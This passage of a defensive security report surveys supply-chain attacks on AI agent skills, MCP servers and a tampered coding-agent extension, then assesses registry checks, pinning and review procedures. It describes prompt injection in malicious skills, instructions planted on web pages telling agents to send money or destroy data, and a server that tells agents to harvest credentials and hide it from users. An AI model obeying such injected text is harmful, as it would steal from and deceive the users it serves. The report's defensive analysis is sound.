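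Accidental flaws in skills also tend to be present at publication. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Of the skills that depended on a package version with a known flaw, 78.3% did so on the day they were published. In npm, most packages become vulnerable after release, when someone discovers a flaw in code they already use. But an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so a registry that blocked them all would mostly block harmless skills.

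### Harmful from the first upload

ClawHavoc, the best-known campaign on ClawHub, relied on publishing many malicious skills. According to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), the 341 malicious skills in the Koi Security audit mentioned earlier stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and access keys, and one attacker had published 335 of them. The audit therefore found at most seven attackers, and is mainly evidence of how easily one person could publish malicious skills in bulk.

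A second audit from the same week in February, done for Snyk by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, in *Technical Report*), scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. That is 1.9%, compared with 12% in Koi's audit. The team had not had time to check every flagged skill by hand, so 76 is a minimum, though it counts copies of the same skill separately if they appeared under different names or accounts. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out.

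All 76 skills contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the two work well together because the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. All 76 also triggered a check for suspicious downloads. The harmful program may be on another site, but a reviewer can see from the first day that the skill contains an odd request to fetch it.

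The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed MCP servers. Some servers used web addresses whose registration had expired, so a stranger could register them and answer agents' calls. Others ran behind consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. In a separate demonstration, OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

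### Skills that fetch new instructions

Some skills download code or instructions each time they run, so their behaviour can change without a new upload. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills (about 116) and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones (about 16). PromptArmor counted any skill with a link to a package or web address and got a much higher figure, about half of all skills.

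None of these figures shows that any attacker passed a review with a clean page and replaced it afterwards.

Such a link can give a legitimate publisher great power over agents. For example, the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, runs every few hours without supervision, checks the site for a new version of its own instructions and replaces the old text with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that Moltbook's operator, or an intruder on its site, could therefore redirect the agents of all its users. They put the number of users at 1.5 million and report no such attack. A hash of the installed files would detect the new text only after the agent had obeyed the instruction to download it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace, which can at least scan each version.

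### Planted instructions on live web pages

Researchers cannot easily check past versions of a web page, so it is harder to establish when the harmful content appeared. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions planted on live websites but does not give the dates they appeared.

The most elaborate example is a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the advertisement. A script added some of the text after the page had loaded, so a scanner would need to examine the page after the script ran as well as its source code. Unit 42 called this the first real attack of its kind it knew of, but had not confirmed that any such attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use.

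Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, recommend a fake betting site or print the word "cabbage" five million times. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 based these categories on what the text requested, not on what any agent did. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" whether it comes from a criminal who hopes the command will run or a blogger who may be protesting against unwanted crawlers.

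Many attackers made little effort to hide their instructions. Of these instructions, 37.8% were in visible text, often in a page's footer, where few people look. Unit 42 gives only percentages, not the number of pages it examined, so we can't tell from its findings how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

### Clean versions first

In September 2025, Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package named postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

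Koi says the postmark-mcp package had earned developers' trust over fifteen versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. Fifteen clean releases in two days look more like preparation than a long record of good behaviour, although a developer fixing early bugs could also release that often. A user who judged the package by its version number would have thought it was older than it was.

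A review of an early version could have revealed the impersonation, because Postmark's own project was on GitHub and Postmark had not published the npm package. It could not have revealed the theft, which depended on a line added later. That line worked without any change to the tool's description. The agent's call listed only the recipients the user wanted, and the program then added the extra one outside the model's context. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but installed copies continued to forward mail.

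Zenity Labs found attackers using a similar method on a larger scale on skills.sh, a skill registry run by Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills under lookalike names, left them harmless for a while, and later added code that steals passwords and keys. Zenity found dozens of dangerous variants. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but people who had already installed them had to delete their own copies.

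Scanning each new version could have caught the change, but the warning would also have had to reach users who had installed the skill long before.

### A definition that changed after three calls

Some malicious servers can change what an agent reads without an update. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar discovered in August 2026. Its MCP server, productivity-suite, offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. Both worked normally at first. After an agent's third call, the server returned new text with instructions to look for login keys and cloud passwords and to hide the search from the user.

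The harmful text was in the server's public code from the beginning, so anyone who read the code could have found it. But a reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen only harmless descriptions. The server counted calls separately for each client, so a new reviewer and a regular user could receive different definitions at the same time. The July 2026 MCP specification forbids this.

Fogel recommends pinning the definitions, which would expose Deadbugz if the application checks them at every refresh. The fingerprint also has to cover MCP's prompts, the ready-made instructions that a server can offer alongside its tools, because the server returned its altered text through those too.

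The attackers tried to spread the server through pull requests (proposed changes to other people's code). On 10 August, one GitHub account sent 23 of them to AI and developer-tool projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden local file, and two tried to get the server listed in directories. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were open, and none had been merged through GitHub's usual process. Fogel observed the harmful text by sending harmless requests and does not identify any agent that acted on it, so Deadbugz shows that attackers have adopted the technique but does not show that it has worked.

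### An official extension altered in the store

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced an honest publisher's software, the Claude Code extension, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a code editor. The Cursor editor's marketplace distributed the altered copy to as many as 5,000 users for about 11 hours that day, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

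Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack back to a supplier:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, and Fireworks exposed it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding sessions, some of which contained passwords and other credentials.
3. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's online business services.
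4. The attacker then used a stolen internal credential to put the altered extension in the marketplace's cache, the store from which it serves downloads.

None of these steps required access to Anthropic's systems. Microsoft, which analysed the extension, reported that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

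The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how it planted a key for remote login, set itself to restart with the computer and tried to open a connection that would let the attacker back in. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that seemed to hold passwords or access keys. Remote login failed on most machines because the code lacked the administrator rights to switch it on, but the code still planted keys and sent out data. Uninstalling the extension did not remove what the code had left behind.

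The listing was the official one, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security, so checking the publisher would not have helped. The version number did not protect anyone who selected one of the affected releases, 2.1.312 or 2.1.313, because the marketplace could attach that number to whatever file was in its cache. Developers would have been safe if they had pinned an earlier version or compared the file with a hash or signature obtained directly from Anthropic.

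Waiting a day would also have protected organisations from the altered extension, because Cursor had removed it by then. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a short review period before installing new versions of developer tools, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. This only helps if someone else discovers the problem during that period.

Phorion, the security company that found the altered extension, initially named the wrong marketplace, Open VSX, and only one of the two affected versions. menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor* describes the correction, published on 31 October. A company that searched its computers using only the first report could have missed affected machines.

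A stored hash protects users only if the agent enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal attack, in which a malicious plugin replaced a trusted one. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini could all install the replacement automatically, even though they had pinned the original to a hash. According to AIR, no marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update their agents.

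### How many people installed the tool

Reports of these attacks often give large download figures, which are poor estimates of the number of victims. For example, postmark-mcp had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen messages a day. A guess of 5% would have given 75 organisations.

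Attackers can also inflate download counts. Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* reports on WhiteCobra, a group that published at least 24 malicious extensions for code editors in 2025. Koi recovered the group's written plan, in which members were to run a script until an extension reached 50,000 downloads, so that developers would think it was popular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that download counts for skills can be faked.

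The attack can still cause serious losses when the count is false. One developer reportedly lost $500,000 to an earlier fake extension from the same group, and a cryptocurrency user with a decade of security experience lost the contents of a wallet.

TechRadar reports 1.7 million downloads of one family of malicious skills on skills.sh. Even if all of these were genuine, some could be repeat downloads by the same person or an automated system. Others could date from when the skills were still harmless, and would have exposed the user only after an update. Cursor, by contrast, gives 5,000 as the maximum number of users affected.

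### Which checks would have caught each attack

The table assesses each case against five checks. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody appears to have replayed them all against the same defences. For skills, "definition hash" means a hash of all the installed files.

| Case | What changed, and when | Entry review | Definition hash | Version pin | Scanner | Limits on outgoing data |
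|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | One line of code, about two days after the first upload | Could spot the impersonation, not the later theft | No | Yes, at 1.0.15 or earlier | Yes; Koi's flagged the new version | Only a check of each message's final recipients |
| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Nothing; harmful when uploaded | Yes | No | No | Probably, for most copies | Could stop stolen data from leaving |
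| Deadbugz, August 2026 | Definitions and prompts, after the third call | Yes, if the reviewer read the code | Yes, if compared at every refresh | No | Only if it read the code or made enough calls | Could stop stolen data from leaving |
| skills.sh clones, 2026 | Skill contents, after a harmless period | Could spot the lookalike name | Yes | Yes, if it fixed the exact contents | Only if it checked the later version | Could stop stolen data from leaving |
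| Claude Code extension, 29 October 2026 | The extension's file in Cursor's marketplace | No | No; a hash of the whole file would | Yes, at an earlier version | Perhaps, by noticing the planted login key | Could stop the reports and the connection, not the planted key |
| Plugin4Shell (demonstration) | The whole plugin, after approval | No | Only if the definition also changed | No; the agents failed to enforce it | Only if it checked the replacement | Depends on what the replacement does |

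For many users, pinning a version would have been less useful than it looks in the table. With postmark-mcp, it protected only people who had installed the package in the two days before it became malicious. Anyone who pinned the newest version after that would have stayed on one that stole data. Pinning works best when users also check the version they pin.

Limits on outgoing data are useful whether the harmful content arrives early or late, but the right limits depend on the tool. A rule that let postmark-mcp contact only Postmark's servers would not have stopped the theft, because each stolen copy went out with the ordinary email. The Claude Code extension did not need to contact the attacker's server, so a list of permitted destinations could have blocked that connection.

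### Attacks that nobody reported

The cases in the table were discovered because they left detectable traces. Koi's system compared one version of a package with the next. The people behind Deadbugz published their code and sent 23 proposals to strangers, and ClawHavoc added hundreds of skills to a registry. The altered Claude Code extension added a labelled login key to users' machines and retried its connection about once a minute.

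The number of reported attacks can't show how many took place, because nobody has measured what share of real attacks researchers catch. Five known cases would mean about six attacks in all if researchers catch nine in ten, but about 500 if they catch one in a hundred.

The cases missing from the table are also unlikely to resemble those in it. None of the table's attacks involved a remote service whose publisher changed the code but kept the definitions and normal replies the same. Such a service could copy every document that agents sent to it, and there would be no package to compare and no changed text to flag. OX's survey suggests that many MCP servers run on infrastructure where this would be possible. There may be no documented case because few publishers have tried it, or because the people whose data they copied had no way to find out.

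## What registries, marketplaces and agent makers do now

After postmark-mcp disappeared from npm, installed copies kept forwarding email to its developer. As of late 2026, none of the registries in the table documents a way to disable a tool that is already installed, though some check more when a tool is submitted than they did a year earlier.

| | Who may publish | Check at entry | When a definition changes | Repeat scans | When an item is removed |
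|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Anyone | None | Server should notify subscribed applications; no new consent required | None required | No provision |
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who proves control of a GitHub account or web domain | Ownership and format | No review, because the registry holds no tool definitions | Left to others | Marked "deleted"; effect on installed copies undocumented |
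| ClawHub | Anyone with an account in good standing | Automated security checks on the exact files | Every new version goes through the same checks; new consent undocumented | Daily, as announced in February 2026; current schedule undocumented | Hidden or revoked; effect on installed copies undocumented |
| skills.sh | Not researched | Scans by Gen, Socket and Snyk | Not researched | Not researched | In one 2026 case, users had to delete their own copies |
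| Microsoft's gateway (draft) | Not applicable; the organisation running it lists allowed and blocked tools | Scan of every definition | Critical alert; no new consent required | Required, but with no set interval | The organisation can block calls; the software stays installed |

"Undocumented" means the organisation's published rules don't cover the question. The table leaves out Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's app review because their rules were not researched.

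### What the MCP specification asks of applications

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has one firm rule about trusting the information a tool provides about itself, which is that applications must treat annotations (optional hints such as "read-only") as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The MCP blog calls this a compromise. Each application decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server, so two applications can follow the rule and still treat the same hint differently.

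Poisoned text usually sits in the description, which this rule doesn't mention. The overview of the previous edition, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), treats descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted too. It also says that applications "must" obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. This "must" isn't binding, because it is in lower case and the document's conventions make the word binding only in capitals. The current text on tools says that users "SHOULD" be able to refuse a call, which is weaker than "MUST".

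An application can show an untrusted description to the user or limit what the model may do after reading it, but the specification leaves that choice to developers.

Model Context Protocol's rules on tool changes are also loose. A server should notify subscribed applications when its tool list changes, but the applications don't have to ask the user for approval again. Since July 2026, every tool list has had to include a limit on how long an application may reuse it, but the limit is meant to reduce repeated requests, not to prompt a new review.

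Honest servers also change their tool lists, so asking for consent at every change would interrupt their users. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a developer complains that the editor ignores change notices during a session. If a server offers more tools after the user logs in, the user has to restart the session to get them. An application could avoid most consent requests by accepting removals silently and asking only about new or reworded tools.

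### The official registry leaves scanning to others

The official MCP registry checks who owns a server's name but not what the code does. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves scanning to the package registries that store the code and the marketplaces that copy the listings. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep servers with known security flaws.

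This division of work began with the registry. In 2025, one of its maintainers told Socket that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions.

Package registries have since become stricter. Under the rules in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans each new version before anyone can install it, and publishers can appeal if npm blocks a package. This helps with MCP servers that people install from npm, but a remote server may have no public package to scan. In that case, only marketplaces are left to check the server, and the MCP registry allows but does not require them to do so.

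GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw in the ownership check for servers distributed as container images. If the site storing an image refused the registry's request because it had received too many, the registry accepted the entry without checking who owned the image. For every other type of package, the registry treated a failed request as an error.

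Once a version is in the registry, the publisher has to submit a new version to change its details. This preserves a record of the description and address that users saw, but the responses from a remote server at that address can still change.

### ClawHub checks each release

ClawHub had hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026 and now has the most detailed entry rules in the table. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub keeps each release out of search and downloads until those exact files have passed automated checks. If the checks find malicious content, time out or fail repeatedly, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

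ClawHub checks skills with SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and its own review system. A.I.G can't currently inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This is sensible, since text-based skills rarely need such files.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that each skill gets two labels. The audit status, such as "pass", "review" or "malicious", is advice to the user on how to react. The risk level measures how much harm the skill's powers could do. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might get "review" and "medium" without being malicious. Separating the labels addresses a problem with SkillSpector's warnings, which can make a legitimate but powerful skill look like an attack.

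OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub also prohibit skills that run the newest version of a remote package unless a reviewer can clearly see what will run. Enforcing this rule would close off one common way for a skill to change without a new upload.

Users can't count on ClawHub to re-scan a skill after it passes, though it may do so. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would re-scan all active skills every day. By November, the audit page no longer listed VirusTotal among its scanners and gave no schedule for repeat scans.

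Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that had got past the earlier checks. Two of them installed password-stealing programs on Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that published them after Unit 42 reported the skills.

OpenClaw users can also install skills listed on skills.sh. When they do, ClawHub selects one specific saved version of the skill's code repository, so later edits don't reach the user unnoticed. OpenClaw labels these skills "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keeps the label through updates. Without it, a user who installs all skills with the same command could easily assume they had all gone through the same checks.

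### Microsoft's gateway

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's agents and their MCP servers and inspects the traffic. Microsoft's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), requires a gateway to scan each tool's definition before an agent can use the tool, store a fingerprint of the definition, and raise a critical alert if the tool's description or input format later changes.

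The draft is inconsistent about how serious a changed description is. In its section on drift, a changed description gets the lowest of three ratings, "info", while a removed input field gets "critical". Security staff who looked only at the higher ratings in the drift reports would miss a newly poisoned description.

The draft also contradicts itself on errors. Its first design principle is that every component must refuse when something goes wrong. But if the comparison of old and new definitions fails, the draft requires the gateway to store the new definitions as its baseline and report no change. The gateway would then compare later versions with text that nobody had approved. A developer who implements the draft should instead block the tool when the comparison fails.

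The draft also doesn't require the gateway to suspend a changed tool until someone approves it. Companies can get a similar effect by adding the tool to a list of sensitive tools that need approval for every call.

### When a registry removes a tool

When the maintainers of the official registry remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" and leave the entry readable so that marketplaces can learn of the decision. Model Context Protocol's *Consuming Registry Data* recommends that marketplaces keep each status up to date and suggests copying new data about once an hour. A marketplace that does so will learn of a removal after half an hour on average. An application that already has the server in its settings may never check the registry again, and removal doesn't stop a remote server from responding to requests.

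The "deleted" label also has more than one meaning. The guide for marketplaces says it typically indicates spam, malware or illegal content. But a February 2026 change to the registry's code, recorded in a copy on GitCode, lets publishers mark their own servers as deleted, for example after a rebrand. If applications uninstalled every server with this label, they would also remove harmless ones. A separate field for the reason would let applications tell the difference.

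Applications could check a list of known malicious tools each time they start, and suspend any match until the user decides what to do. This would have limited the damage from postmark-mcp. However, the list's owner could interrupt other people's work, and scanners raise so many false alarms that a person would need to confirm each entry.

A company with a gateway can already block a tool for all its staff. Under Microsoft's draft, the blocked list overrides the allowed list, so one entry stops every agent behind the gateway from calling the tool. Malicious code already running on a laptop doesn't need a call from an agent, so someone still has to uninstall it and replace any passwords it could have read.

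### The dispute over command execution

OX Security and Anthropic disagree about whether MCP's software kits should prevent a dangerous use of local servers. An application starts a local server by running a command from its settings. OX's researchers found that GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users supply that command and ran whatever they entered on the machine hosting the agent. The command ran even if no MCP server started and the user got an error message.

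OX traced the behaviour to MCP's official kits and in April 2026 called it a design flaw. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the settings file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this type of connection and make developers responsible for securing their code.

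Anthropic's position is strongest on a personal computer. Starting a local server means running a program, so the kit has to be able to run programs. A list of permitted commands would give limited protection, because many servers start through general-purpose tools that can download and run almost anything. The kit also has no way to determine whether a command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger, but the application does. MCP's rules already make the application responsible. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) set out a requirement, since adopted, that applications get explicit consent before running a local server's installation commands.

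OX has the better argument about hosted services, where a stranger may enter a command that runs on somebody else's machine. The machine's owner never sees a request for permission, so Anthropic's reply doesn't apply. OX says it ran commands on six companies' live services and that its reports led to ten entries in the public list of software flaws, all rated high or critical. When so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default in the shared kits would protect more people than warning each developer. For instance, the kits could accept only commands fixed in the application's code unless the developer switched this limit off.

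Such a default would barely affect personal computers, since their applications could switch it off and ask the user. It would also require changing a kit that many products depend on, and some would stop working until their developers adapted them. OX's figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate of how many are at risk, not a count of those attacked.

Permission is also a weak safeguard on a personal computer, since most people in Anthropic's own test failed to reject a clearly dangerous command.

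### Open marketplaces and curated lists

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on a public registry's checks can keep a curated list of tools reviewed by someone it trusts. Trail of Bits publishes such a list for skills and notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff. Some lists link to the publisher's copy of a tool, while others store the reviewed copy.

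| | Open marketplace | Curated list of links | Curated store of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tens of thousands of items | Only approved items | Only approved items |
| Speed of updates | As soon as any automated checks finish | As soon as the publisher releases them | After review |
| Cost of review | Low for each item | One review for each item | One review for each item and each update |
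| A compromised publisher's new version | Reaches users if it passes the checks | Reaches users without another review | Reaches nobody until the curator copies it |

The time needed for review limits how much a curated list can cover. Reviewing the 25,423 servers that were in the official registry in late August would take about 8,500 hours at 20 minutes each, while reviewing 50 would take about 17. Most organisations need only a small part of the registry, so they may lose little from the narrower coverage. But if staff can't get a tool they need, some will install it anyway. The Coalition for Secure AI calls servers that an organisation hasn't authorised "shadow" servers and warns that nobody monitors them. A curator therefore needs to answer requests for new tools quickly.

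A curated list of links should record the exact version and hash of each downloadable tool, because the publisher can change what a link leads to after the tool is listed. A list cannot store a copy of a remote service.

Storing copies protects against a compromised publisher, but an intruder who gets into the store can reach every user at once, as happened with the copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The store should require a second person to approve each change, and users' machines should check each copy's hash against a record kept elsewhere.

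### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning a tool to one version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates, and automatic updates install both. Delaying each update is a compromise, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

Suppose one release in 500 is malicious, and 80% of malicious releases are exposed within a week. Waiting a week to install each update then avoids an attack in 0.16% of updates (0.8/500). Suppose also that when a fix for a serious flaw comes out, attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of breaking into a copy that lacks the fix. Waiting a week to install it then adds a risk of about 0.7%. If both kinds of attack do equal damage, an organisation should wait a week before installing ordinary releases but install the serious fix at once. If one release in 100 were malicious, waiting would avoid an attack in 0.8% of updates, and delaying even the fix by a week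 would be slightly safer.

Attackers can exploit a fast route by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The organisation therefore has to confirm the flaw through another channel, such as a public vulnerability database or the publisher's security page, before it skips the wait. A workable procedure would be:

1. Record each tool's source, exact version, hashes of its files and definitions, and the machines that have it. Name a person responsible for it.
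2. Check every day for new releases, published flaws and changes of status in the registry.
3. Leave an ordinary release for a week. If a release fixes a serious flaw that affects the organisation, confirm the flaw independently and review the release the same day. If nobody can do that, switch the tool off until someone can.
4. Compare the new version with the approved one, including its definitions, packages, outside addresses and requests for passwords or keys. Compare the definitions with the first approved text as well, to catch a series of small edits.
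5. Run the new version in a sandbox with dummy data and no real passwords.
6. Pin the new version and give it to a few users before the rest. Keep the old version in case the new one fails, unless the old one has a serious flaw.
7. If a tool turns out to be malicious, block it, uninstall it everywhere, remove anything it left behind and replace the passwords and keys it could have read.
8. Every three months, check that each pinned tool still has an active maintainer, and replace those that don't.

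A private registry can track these stages. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes one for MCP servers that marks each version as draft, active, deprecated or deleted. A new release could stay a draft during its one-week wait and become active after the review.

The procedure only partly works for remote services, because users get every fix and malicious change as soon as the publisher makes it. An organisation can still pin a service's definitions and suspend the service if those definitions change.
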